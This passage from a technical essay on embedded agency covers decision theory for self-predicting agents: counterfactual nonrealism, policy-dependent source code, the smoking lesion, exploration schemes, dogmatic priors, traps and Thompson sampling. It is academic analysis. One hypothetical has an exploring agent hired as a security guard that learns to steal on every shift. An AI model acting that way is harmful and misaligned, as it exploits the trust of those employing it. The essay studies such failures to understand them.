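Taylor later wrote a version in linear logic, where using an assumption consumes it. Emmy has a single token called "Start", which she can exchange for $5 or for $10. Both exchanges are available to her while she reasons, but she can make only one. Another rule lets her conclude that her program returns "ten" once she has taken the $10. She can't apply this rule before she acts, so she can't use her code to work out what she will do. This approach works only if the program has no deadline. If it had to answer within a fixed number of steps, Emmy could run it for that many steps and see what it returns. That is a serious restriction for a physical agent, which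 usually has to act by some time.

Suppose Emmy somehow learns that her program returns "five". Taking the $10 would contradict this, so she can prove that taking it leads to anything, including a million dollars. If she chooses the action with the highest payoff she can prove, she takes the $10, so what she learned can't have been true. An agent that noticed only the worst payoff it could prove for the $10 would take the $5, and its program would return "five" as it had learned.

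Taylor's main worry about nonrealism was that it makes another agent's choice hard to judge. An onlooker who has already worked out that Emmy takes the $10 can prove that she gets a million dollars if she takes the $5. One commenter thought this did no harm, because whoever knows more is more right. But the onlooker has nothing useful to compare Emmy's choice with precisely because they know more than she did.

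### Different code all along

Taylor's other proposal, policy-dependent source code, starts from the agent's policy, which is the rule that gives its action for each history of observations. A program can't follow two policies. So if the robot had done Y after reading that its code was A, its code would have been different. Assuming it reads its code correctly, it would never have read "A". The world in which it does Y is then an ordinary possible world in which the robot runs a different program.

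For each bill, Emmy supposes that her code is some program that takes it, and uses her model of the world to predict what she would get. A proof that program A takes the $5 doesn't undermine her prediction for the $10, because if she takes the $10 she isn't running A. Taylor concludes that this agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

One drawback of the proposal is that what Emmy reads about her code today depends on what she would do afterwards, whereas standard models of an agent and its environment let observations depend only on earlier actions. Another is that supposing she has different code means supposing a different past, in which her programmers wrote something else. That requires different initial conditions, different random events or even different laws of physics.

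Emmy also has to decide which other program to suppose she is. Taylor agreed with a commenter that her proposal doesn't settle this, but thought the choice makes no difference in most decision problems. Another commenter suggested a program A′ that is identical to A except that it takes the other action in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as the version of her idea that changes the code least, but warned that many ways of inserting a special case are "stupid" and that a troll could punish them.

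### Three programs

Demski objected in the comments that the program most likely to act differently may be nothing like the agent making the choice. Suppose a robot at a fork expects to go left and considers what sort of program would go right. That program might be similar to the robot's own but rate the right-hand path higher. It might also have different goals, or not maximise anything.

Taylor thought the last two explanations were more reasonable. It is easier to imagine that a program has a different goal than to see how it could pursue a fixed goal and choose what is obviously worse for it. Demski accepted that such a program might be the most plausible, but objected that the outcome for a very different agent, in a world that may also be very different, seems to have little to do with what this agent should do now.

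In a made-up example, Emmy is at a fork where the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10. She thinks she is one of three programs. The three include a maximiser, which takes whichever path it estimates to be worth more, and a non-maximiser, which goes right for no good reason and later loses 50 through bad choices.

| Program | Prior probability | Path | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
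| Maximiser | 0.9 | Left | 5 |
| Maximiser | 0.001 | Right | 10 |
| Non-maximiser | 0.099 | Right | −40 |

The probability that she goes right is 0.001 + 0.099, or 0.1. Given that she does, the probability that she is a non-maximiser is 0.099/0.1, or 0.99. Going right is therefore worth

10 − 0.99 × 50 = −39.5,

while going left is worth 5, so she goes left.

A maximiser that makes its estimates as Emmy does will go left, even though the right-hand path yields more. Her low estimate is therefore self-confirming, as Eve's was. Only a maximiser that makes its estimates in some other way goes right.

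Again, only the relative probability of the two explanations matters. Going right would look better only if maximisers that go right were more than nine times as likely as non-maximisers, and in the example they are 99 times less likely.

Emmy gets a different answer if she picks the other program, A′, by changing her own as little as possible. This A′ goes right at this fork and maximises everywhere else, so it gets 10. A causal decision theorist would hold the probability of being a non-maximiser at 0.099 on both paths. Going right is then worth 10 − 4.95 = 5.05, and going left 0.05. Nonrealism doesn't help if Emmy wants a guaranteed payoff and knows nothing more about her code, because the most she can guarantee from going right is −40.

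*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that people have looked too hard for one correct procedure. It treats counterfactual beliefs more like probabilities, in that very different ones can be reasonable and a theory only needs to supply a few coherence conditions. On this view, Emmy may simply believe that going right would pay 10. This permits the good answer but doesn't explain why an agent should start with that belief instead of the one that keeps it going left.

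### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Taylor expected policy-dependent source code to have much in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent you are as a consequence of what you do. She likened Demski's objection to the smoking lesion problem, a standard argument against EDT in which a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless and enjoyable, but smokers get cancer more often because more of them have the lesion.

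In the usual analysis of *Smoking Lesion*, a CDT agent smokes because smoking doesn't affect whether it gets cancer. A naive EDT agent abstains because smoking is evidence of cancer. An agent that follows functional decision theory smokes because its decision procedure has no influence on the lesion.

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends managing the news, which means acting to get good evidence instead of good results. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), think he was right but chose a poor example. He relied on Newcomb's problem, where several rivals of EDT, including functional decision theory, give the same advice. EDT and functional decision theory give different advice in the smoking lesion, so it looks like a better example, if it can be stated consistently.

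The best-known reply on behalf of EDT is the tickle defence. If the lesion works by giving people an urge to smoke, you can notice the urge before you decide. Suppose that 80% of people with the urge have the lesion, among those who smoke and those who don't alike. Once you feel the urge, your chance of having the lesion is 80% whatever you do. The urge screens off the evidence that smoking would otherwise provide, so an EDT agent smokes.

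The lesion might instead bypass people's reasons and make them smoke regardless of what they decide. But then it is pointless to ask what EDT recommends, since they aren't acting on its recommendation. The statistics are also a problem, because if everyone follows EDT and so nobody smokes, the lesion can't make anyone in this population more likely to smoke.

Emmy could use the tickle defence at the fork. If she notices herself comparing expected payoffs, she has evidence that she is a maximiser before she goes either way. If this rules out her being the non-maximiser, going right is worth 10, and she goes right. With the probabilities above, though, the evidence is strong enough to make her go right only if fewer than about one non-maximiser in 890 would notice itself making the same comparison.

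She can also learn too much. If she works out that she is the maximiser that goes left, she assigns probability zero to going right and no longer has an estimate for it. The defence works when an agent knows what kind of program it is but hasn't yet worked out what that program will do.

### Robots that can't see what they want

Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to repair the example by making such introspection impossible. (A steelman is the strongest version of an argument.) It starts from the idea that EDT and CDT would give the same answer to an ideal agent that could condition on every input to its decision. When a real agent can't do this, CDT might prevent a mistake by ignoring a correlation that the missing information would have screened off.

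His example is about robots without access to their source code. One part of each robot holds its beliefs. A second part holds its desires and uses them, together with the beliefs, to choose an action. The first part can't observe the second, so the robot's only beliefs about its desires are those it can infer from its actions.

Half of the robots like smoking and gain 10 from it. The other half are indifferent to it and lose 1 if they smoke, the cost of something to smoke. Every robot loses 100 if destroyed. A hunter has a list of the serial numbers of all the robots that like smoking and destroys those robots, whether or not they smoke. Each robot knows all this but not which kind it is.

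Suppose the robots follow EDT, but each also smokes at random with a small probability ε. The indifferent robots have no other reason to smoke. If the others smoked only at that rate too, smoking would be no evidence of which kind of robot one is, so they would choose to smoke. If the others all smoked, smoking would mean almost certain destruction, for a total of −90, while abstaining would mean almost certain survival, so they would stop. They therefore smoke at an intermediate rate, where smoking and abstaining have equal expected utility.

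A commenter worked out how often that is. With equal numbers of each kind, the robots that like smoking smoke about 1.5 times as often as the indifferent ones, so 60% of the robots that smoke are on the hunter's list, compared with about half of those that abstain. For a robot that likes smoking, smoking is then worth 10 − 60 = −50, the same as abstaining. If 95% of all the robots liked smoking, about 53% of those would smoke, because abstaining would no longer be much evidence that a robot is off the list.

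CDT robots that like smoking all smoke. They put their chance of being on the list at one half whether or not they smoke, so smoking is worth −40 and abstaining is worth −50. They are right, because smoking doesn't attract the hunter. Demski thinks choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help the EDT robots, because there is no useful state of greater ignorance in which they could make the choice.

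Another commenter changed the payoffs so that CDT seems to do worse. The robots no longer mind being destroyed. A robot that likes smoking gains 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it soon afterwards, but if it survives, it becomes ill and loses 90. An indifferent robot loses 100 by smoking whatever happens, and abstaining is worth 0 to both kinds. An EDT robot that likes smoking reasons that only such a robot would smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will destroy it and it will gain 10. A CDT robot that likes smoking gives itself an even chance of being on the list and values smoking at −40, so it abstains and misses out on the 10.

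Demski called the example excellent, but another reader defended the CDT robot with the analogy of a magic sword that guides good people to heroic deeds and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. Someone who has no idea whether they are good or evil would be sensible to leave the sword alone. A person might feel a warm glow at the thought of carrying it and infer that they were good, but the robots can't observe any such feeling in themselves.

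The commenter who changed the payoffs thought both examples depend on an inconsistency. When an EDT robot that likes smoking considers that it might be indifferent, it still values that outcome as a robot that likes smoking would, so it uses its desires in one part of the calculation and is ignorant of them in another. This is a good reason not to treat either example as decisive. Demski himself calls the robots a bad design, though he thinks they are a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems and a fair model of how people can be ignorant of their own values.

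Such a case is harder to construct for an agent that can see what it has been thinking. One commenter tried with a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, which the agent thinks has a 50% chance of success. The agent can first run a calculation that lowers its payoff by 10 but changes its estimate of success to either 1% or 99%. Running the calculation first is worth 34.5 on average, compared with −450 for attempting the mission without it. The commenter feared that an EDT agent that always ran the calculation would reason that if it attempted the mission, the result must have been 99%. Attempting the mission would then look worth 89, so the agent would skip the calculation. Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't yet run the calculation, so the agent can't draw this inference.

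### Judging code before and after working out what it does

Emmy could judge her possible programs from her prior, or wait until she has updated on what she has seen and worked out. The usual argument for judging from the prior uses a problem called counterfactual mugging. In a typical version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails.

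Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth $4,950 on average, but once the agent has seen tails, paying only costs it $100. An agent that updates before choosing therefore refuses to pay, and so follows a policy it would have rejected before the toss. Taylor's nonrealist agent does this. An agent that chooses its whole policy from its prior would pay, and Taylor thought choosing this way was the natural use of policy-dependent source code.

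Judging code from the prior is harder than judging a bet on a coin, because before Emmy has analysed a program, she can only guess what it does. The 0.001 for a maximiser that goes right would be such a guess. Demski argued that there is no reason to expect these guesses to be good, and that improving them takes reasoning, which means updating on what one works out. But if Emmy updates on the fact that her own program goes left, she again faces the problems of spurious counterfactuals, exploration and Troll Bridge.

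Taylor's agent combines the two approaches by updating on the mathematics it works out but not on what it observes. Emmy can then learn that program A goes left while still treating it as an open question whether her program is A. Demski liked this because nobody had found a satisfactory way to treat logical and empirical uncertainty alike, but treating them so differently felt wrong to him.

Demski also doubted that such an agent could learn from experience. Suppose it chooses between the same two paths every day, and one yields a reward of 10 and the other 5. To evaluate the worse path, the agent has to imagine a program that takes it despite all the evidence so far. Such programs might exist mainly in worlds where that evidence was a fluke and this path usually yields 100, in which case the agent would choose the worse path.

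He illustrated the danger with a series of programs that have exceptions written into them. Program N takes the worse path whenever it has had at least N turns and has taken that path on at most one turn in N. Suppose that about a tenth of the worlds that produce these programs are far richer than the agent's own. Then one of the first ten or so programs, say program 10, will have a world that looks wonderful. Each time the agent's share of worse choices falls to one in ten, program 10 would take the worse path. The agent takes it too, because otherwise it would prove that it isn't program 10 and so isn't in the wonderful world. It never learns to take the better path more than 90% of the time, so in the long run it averages no more than 9.5 a day.

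Demski admitted he was guessing how such an agent would reason, and Taylor hadn't specified a decision procedure that would settle the question. Taylor replied that an agent's utility function is a description of its policy, so an agent still choosing its policy has only a provisional idea of what it maximises. If it makes strange exceptions, it should expect to find that the process that produced it tends to produce agents with complicated goals. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but thought his problem probably remained.

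Taylor later moved back towards counterfactual nonrealism, though not confidently, after working out the version in linear logic. Her new concern was that policy-dependent source code requires a collection of deterministic universes, in which the agent can have different programs, instead of a single universe. In a comment on Wei Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, she still endorsed the linear-logic version and wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought. The post lists how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals among the problems that, as far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved.

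## Whether the uncertainty leads to exploration

At the fork, Emmy never goes right, so she never finds out that the right-hand path is worth 10. The reader who asked how Emmy could be certain of her own code thought that uncertainty about it would give her a reason to keep exploring. She could explore in several ways. She could think longer about the right-hand path without leaving the fork. She could take it once because she expects what she learns to be worth the trip. Or she could end up on it without judging the trip worthwhile, because a circuit failed or because her program makes her try every path occasionally.

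Of these options, thinking longer is usually the safest and takes the fewest resources, and it may be enough when the whole problem is a few lines of code. But if two hypotheses about the path fit everything Emmy knows so far equally well, she can't tell which is true by thinking, and someone has to walk down the path to find out.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose an agent plays N rounds and presses one of two levers in each. Lever A always gives a reward of 5. Lever B has a 0.1 probability of giving 10 in every round, and otherwise gives 0 in every round. B's expected reward in a single round is 1, so an agent that plays only once should press A.

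With more rounds, one press of B settles what it pays. If it pays 10, the agent keeps pressing it, and if it pays nothing, the agent goes back to A. The expected totals are

always A: 5N

B first: 0.1 × 10N + 0.9 × 5(N − 1) = 5.5N − 4.5.

These are equal at N = 9, so the trial pays from 10 rounds on.

This calculation uses only the agent's beliefs about the lever. The agent's doubt about its own implementation affects the result only if it changes those beliefs, and it may change them for the worse.

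Suppose the agent also believes, with probability d, that pressing B ends all later reward. It might believe this because it thinks it would press B only if something inside it had broken. It still collects whatever B pays in the first round, which is 1 on average. After that it has a 1 − d chance of playing on, at an average of 5.5 a round. The trial is then worth

1 + (1 − d) × 5.5(N − 1),

compared with 5 + 5(N − 1) for always pressing A. The trial costs 4 in the first round and changes the expected reward in each later round by 0.5 − 5.5d.

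| Probability d that pressing B ends all later reward | Rounds needed before the trial pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.08 | 68 |
| 0.09 | 802 |
| 1/11 or more | No number is enough |

An agent with a long future normally has more reason to experiment, because it has more time to use what it learns. Here a longer future also gives it more to lose, and once d reaches 1/11 the possible loss outweighs the possible gain at every horizon. If every fault that made the agent press B were fatal, d would be below 1/11 only if the agent were more than ten times as likely to press B deliberately as by accident. That is close to the 9.1q that Eve needed in the Cosmic Ray Problem.

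An agent can be right to stop experimenting even when nothing threatens it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and 1/4 to it having already come, and spreads the rest over later steps. It weights each step's reward 90% as much as the previous step's.

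On a scale where a reward of 1/2 forever is worth 0.5, trying the doubtful action at once is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore early on. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. It still assigns some probability to the action starting to give one later, but another trial is now worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so it never tries again.

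### A prior that prevents every trial

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that AIXI, a Bayesian agent, can give every computable environment positive probability and still never explore. For any computable policy, such as always pressing A, they construct a prior of this kind that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. They call this a dogmatic prior.

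The construction starts from an ordinary prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter add one more environment, which behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They call this outcome "hell". They weight the new environment against the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to s, where s can be arbitrarily small.

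While the agent follows the policy, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change the ratio. If the agent departs from the policy, it has a probability of 1/(1 + s) of never receiving any reward again. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing is worth at most s/(1 + s), which is less than s. As long as the policy is worth more than s, AIXI follows it.

With s = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any departure from its policy ends all reward, so it values departing at less than 0.01. If lever A gives half the maximum reward, the agent presses A forever, however much B would have given. In a worse example from Leike and Hutter, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its policy gets only every third bit right. A coin toss would be right half the time, but an average reward of 1/3 per round is enough to keep the agent on its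 policy. It leaves the policy only when it expects almost no reward from staying. The threat of losing all reward also fails if the agent cares only about the next reward, because it then places no value on later ones.

AIXI is a dualistic agent, so it never divides by zero when it evaluates an action. Under this prior it still has a spurious counterfactual, which shows that a well-defined value for every action isn't enough to make an agent explore.

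The dogmatic prior is artificial, and Leike and Hutter say that the programming language it corresponds to should count as unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves the result for more kinds of environment class by adding, for each environment, a copy that punishes departures from the policy. An embedded agent could arrive at a similar belief less artificially. If it thinks it would depart from its policy only when badly damaged, it expects departures to end in disaster, and it will see no evidence to the contrary while it follows the policy.

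### Faults as free experiments

Perhaps the agent doesn't have to decide to explore, because hardware faults will sometimes make it explore anyway. If a fault makes the agent press B, it gets to try B without needing a reason to choose it.

An actual fault can also correct an error that uncertainty about faults does not. For example, Garrabrant's rich trader keeps the agent taking the $5 by placing bets that are void unless the agent takes the $10. A commenter under *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* proposed adding traders who would keep the estimated probability of every action above some minimum. The reply was that this wouldn't cost the rich trader anything. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, and the market merely expecting it to is not enough.

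But faults are very rare. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions a day, and a fault makes it take the other action in one decision in a billion. It gets one sample of the other action about every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. If its decisions are of a thousand different kinds, each equally common, it gets one sample of each kind about every 2,700 years. An agent that deliberately tried the other action once in a thousand decisions would get 1,000 samples a day. More reliable hardware makes the wait for an accidental sample longer.

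The samples may also be misleading. A flipped bit in the command to the arm might make the agent press B and change nothing else, which would be a fair test of the lever. But a fault in the agent's memory could also corrupt its record of what it pressed or received. Suppose B pays 10, but half of the faults that make the agent press B also make it record a payoff of 0. The agent's samples of B then average 5, and B looks no better than A.

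In the Cosmic Ray Problem, every accidental sample misleads Eve in the same way. However long she lives, she will record a loss of $900 each time a ray makes her take the $100. Those records are correct about taking the $100 by accident, but she needs to know what would happen if she took it deliberately.

### Exploring by rule

Under ε-exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, so it occasionally tries every action, regardless of what it expects the action to do. Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do* (2020) shows how to build this into an agent with no source of random numbers.

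His agent has a logical inductor that estimates the probability of statements about the agent's own output. Suppose a program goes left if it estimates its probability of going left to be below one half, and goes right otherwise. If it went left too often, it would come to predict this and go right instead. It ends up unable to predict its own action any better than it could predict a coin toss.

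Garrabrant then gives an agent a real choice between going left, which always wins, and going right, which wins half the time. The agent estimates its chance of winning each way and goes whichever way has the higher estimate. It may still go right forever, because the inductor could put the chance of winning on the left near zero, and the agent would then never go left and get a result that corrects the estimate.

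Adding two checks before the comparison fixes this. If the agent thinks its probability of going left is below ε, it goes left, and the second check does the same for going right. This resembles the chicken rule, except that it requires near certainty instead of proof. The agent now goes left often enough to learn that it wins there, and in the long run it goes right only about a fraction ε of the time.

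Ben Pace, who was asking questions at the talk, suggested it was awful for an agent to need such an odd rule to have accurate beliefs, when it would only be pretending that it might follow the rule. Garrabrant agreed it was awful but denied the agent was pretending, since it really does explore with probability ε. He called exploration "the best thing we have right now" for dealing with spurious counterfactuals.

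The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant argue that it could otherwise treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about other rounds. Suppose it presses B only every thousandth round and knows this. When B pays 10, the agent may conclude only that B pays 10 in rounds divisible by 1,000. In the market version, the rich trader could bet against B in all the other rounds without risk, because the agent never presses B then. If nobody can predict when the agent will explore, the trader has no safe rounds.

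### Exploring less and less often

An agent that explores at a fixed rate ε keeps losing utility to exploration indefinitely. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), a write-up of an idea of Garrabrant's, examines whether the rate can fall to zero while the agent still explores enough to bankrupt any trader who bets against a good action.

If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ in round n, the rate falls too fast. The expected number of trials over all time is

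1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

so a rich enough trader can survive them. A rate of 1/n looks better. It also goes to zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The agent can expect about 14 trials in the first million rounds and about 21 in the first billion. At a million decisions a day, that is 14 trials on the first day and 7 more over the next 1,000 days.

But a trader can choose to bet against B only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the kth of these rounds the agent explores with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected total number of trials is again only 1. If the agent's most important decisions fall in those rounds, it may get every one of them wrong. For any simple rate that falls to zero, a trader can find rounds far enough apart for this to work.

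Garrabrant's solution covers all such sets of rounds at once. Take every infinite set X of rounds that a fast program can pick out, and give each a positive weight p(X) so that the weights add up to 1. In the kth round of X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. Its total probability of exploring in round n is

Σ_X p(X)·X_n,

where X_n is 1/k if n is the kth member of X, and 0 if n is not in X. This total still goes to zero, but the expected number of trials within each set is unlimited. Only traders that run fast programs take part in the market, so no trader can find a set of rounds that is safe forever.

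The guarantee holds only in the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. If a set has a weight of one in a thousand, its own term in the sum contributes one expected trial only after about 10⁴³⁴ rounds of that set.

A later post, *A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* (2018), found a gap in the obvious proof that the agent never stops exploring. The proof uses a trader who bets against exploration whenever the market gives it a probability of about 1/k. If the agent stopped exploring, this trader would make unlimited money, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. But if the trader learns only much later whether the agent explored, it has to keep betting before its earlier bets pay out, and its possible debt grows without limit. If it waits for the results, it bets too rarely to profit from such small probabilities. According to a later update to the post, the proof works if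 there is a known limit, which may grow over time, on how long the trader has to wait.

### What a random theft teaches

An agent can learn the wrong thing even with unlimited exploration. Demski and Garrabrant describe an ε-exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it could get away with it.

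Suppose the job pays 100 a shift and stealing adds 50. The interviewer hires any applicant whose code makes it steal on fewer than 1% of its shifts. An agent that explores theft on one shift in a thousand gets the job. Every time it steals, it receives 150 instead of 100, so it concludes that it should steal on every shift. The next time it applies, the interviewer sees this in its code and rejects it.

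The agent's data were accurate, but they came from rare, unpredictable thefts, and the agent used them to predict the result of stealing habitually. Thefts caused by faults would have misled it in the same way, because the interviewer would have found no plan to steal in the agent's code.

Garrabrant gives a similar example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The agent chooses between the $5 and the $10, and also gets a much larger reward for assigning a high probability to taking the $5. It has already estimated this probability when it chooses, so a random choice of the $10 always earns $5 more than the $5 would have. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 nearly always. If the extra reward is $100 times the estimated probability and ε = 0.01, the agent receives about $11 a round, when it could have had about $104 by nearly always taking the $5.

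The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma when an agent plays against an equally powerful agent that tries to imitate it. Suppose both start by cooperating, with the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma. When the first agent defects at random, the imitator doesn't predict this and cooperates, so the first agent gets $4 instead of $3 and learns to defect. The imitator gradually learns to expect this and defects too, and each ends up with $1.

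*Predictable Exploration* (2017) suggests that an agent explore in ways others can predict. If an agent predictably takes only the opaque box for a while in Newcomb's problem, it learns how much money doing so earns. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, predictable cooperation may just encourage the other player to defect. *Predictable Exploration* therefore proposes that the agent try out whole policies instead of single actions. Here, a policy sets the agent's probability of cooperating for each estimate it might have of the other player's probability of cooperating. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than the agent expects from the other player.

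A trial period would suit the security guard, which could try different rates of theft and see which ones get it fired. But exploration is supposed to be unpredictable, because an agent that knows it is in a trial period can treat that period as a special case and ignore the result afterwards.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Garrabrant warned in the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* that an agent which keeps exploring will eventually do something irreversible. This danger remains even if the rate of exploration falls to zero. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges that an agent must never take an action that would destroy all value forever, and that this contradicts the requirement to keep trying every action forever.

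Cohen and colleagues formalize this conflict as a theorem. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment they eventually do as well as any agent could from the position they have reached. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best possible one to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. An agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as possible from there.

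Cohen and colleagues assume that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximum reward forever. They prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event then either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others. They prove a nearly identical theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

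The proof begins by showing that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some course of action a thousand times and then never again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 1,001st trial. In that environment, the agent would miss this reward and fall short of the best possible result. An agent that must do well in every computable environment therefore has to make the extra trial, and the same argument applies after each further trial.

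If each trial of a dangerous action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 trials and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this result by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misled the field about agents in dangerous environments. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

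The theorem applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, including those where the thousand-and-first jump works. An agent that weighs the value of information can give up this requirement and stop exploring when further trials aren't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that AIXI sometimes stops. But AIXI also stops under a dogmatic prior, when it should continue, and it can't tell from its own observations which situation it is in.

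Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but Mentee is only as safe as the actions the mentor is willing to take. A mentor who sometimes goes right would solve Emmy's problem at the fork, because she would see the right-hand path without having to explain why she was on it.

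### Acting on a randomly chosen hypothesis

At Garrabrant's talk, Stuart Armstrong suggested Thompson sampling as another way to avoid getting stuck. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies it to any countable class of environments that includes the true one. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs. It acts as though that environment were the real one for long enough to cover most of the future the agent cares about, then updates its beliefs and picks again.

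In the two-lever example, the agent assigns probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that lever B gives a reward of 10. Each time it samples an environment, it has a 10% chance of drawing one where B is better, and it then presses B. It doesn't need an exploration rule or waste time on actions that aren't best under any of its hypotheses.

The agent always assigns some probability to the true environment, so it keeps picking that environment and learning how well the best policy there would do. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. They also show that the agent's total loss, compared with the best policy for the true environment, grows more slowly than time, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

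Thompson sampling can lead an agent to overcome an unjustified fear, but it can also lead the agent to act against a justified one. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that pressing B ends all later reward and assigns the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that B gives a reward of 10 forever. While it presses A, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so its beliefs don't change. Each time it samples a hypothesis, it has a 1% chance of choosing the optimistic one and pressing B, so it will almost certainly press B eventually. If the fear was baseless, the agent has escaped from something like a dogmatic prior. But by its own estimate, pressing B had a 99% chance of ending all later reward. It is also one of the agents doomed under Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

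### Testing whatever promises more

Thompson sampling still needs hypotheses about what each action would lead to. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) leaves the payoffs of untaken actions undefined. Its agent faces a series of decision problems, and in each one it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

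A hypothesis in this theory is a procedure that names an option in each round and promises a certain reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it again and again by taking the option it names. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total of (reward − promise) over these tests falls without limit.

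Suppose lever A gives a reward of 0.5, lever B gives 1, and the agent always presses A and expects 0.5. The hypothesis "press B and get 0.9" predicts more than the agent expects in every round, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields 1 and adds 0.1 to the total, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to at least 0.9. By the first condition, it must then earn that much on average, which it can do only by pressing B most of the time. If B gave nothing, each test would lower the total by 0.9. The agent could then keep rejecting the hypothesis, though it would have to keep testing it at longer and longer intervals.

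Garrabrant's rich trader kept the agent from taking the $10 with a pessimistic claim that nobody tested. A pessimistic claim can't do that here, because a hypothesis that predicts a low reward for taking the $10 doesn't require the agent to do anything, whereas the agent has to test one that predicts $10.

The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on the agent's own decision. In one example, option a₀ pays 1/2, and option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would face a contradiction, because whichever option it knew it would choose, the other would pay more. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take a₀. The hypothesis "take a₀ and get 1/2" is always right, so the agent's estimate can't stay below 1/2. The hypothesis "take a₁ and get 1" fails every test, because a₁ pays 0 whenever the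 agent takes it. The agent never has to decide what a₁ would have paid in the rounds when it took a₀.

Like the other guarantees, this one holds only in the limit and requires a long series of decisions, so it doesn't help an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem only once. When two of these agents play a game, they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone, so they may or may not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

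Oesterheld and colleagues also limit themselves to agents that try to maximize reward in the present round and ignore effects on later rounds. Suppose one option is to press a button that ends all later reward, and some hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for pressing it. The agent has to test that hypothesis, and once it has pressed the button, every option gives a reward of 0. If its estimates then also fall to 0, it can still meet both conditions.

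## Formal agents that predict their own actions

Emmy and Eve each weigh a few hypotheses about themselves, all chosen to suit one problem. A general theory would start with a learner that considers every computable hypothesis and let those hypotheses cover the learner's own behaviour. Several researchers have tried to develop such a theory by modifying AIXI, Hutter's dualistic agent.

### From AIXI to a model that includes the agent

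AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. Each environment ν gives the probability of the next percept e (an observation and a reward) after any history h and action a. If the shortest description of ν takes K(ν) bits, ν starts with a weight of 2^−K(ν), so a description that is ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight. AIXI predicts with the weighted average

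ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h)·ν(e | h, a).

After each percept, the agent raises the weights of the environments that predicted the percept well. Its own actions never change the weights, because none of these environments assigns probabilities to actions.

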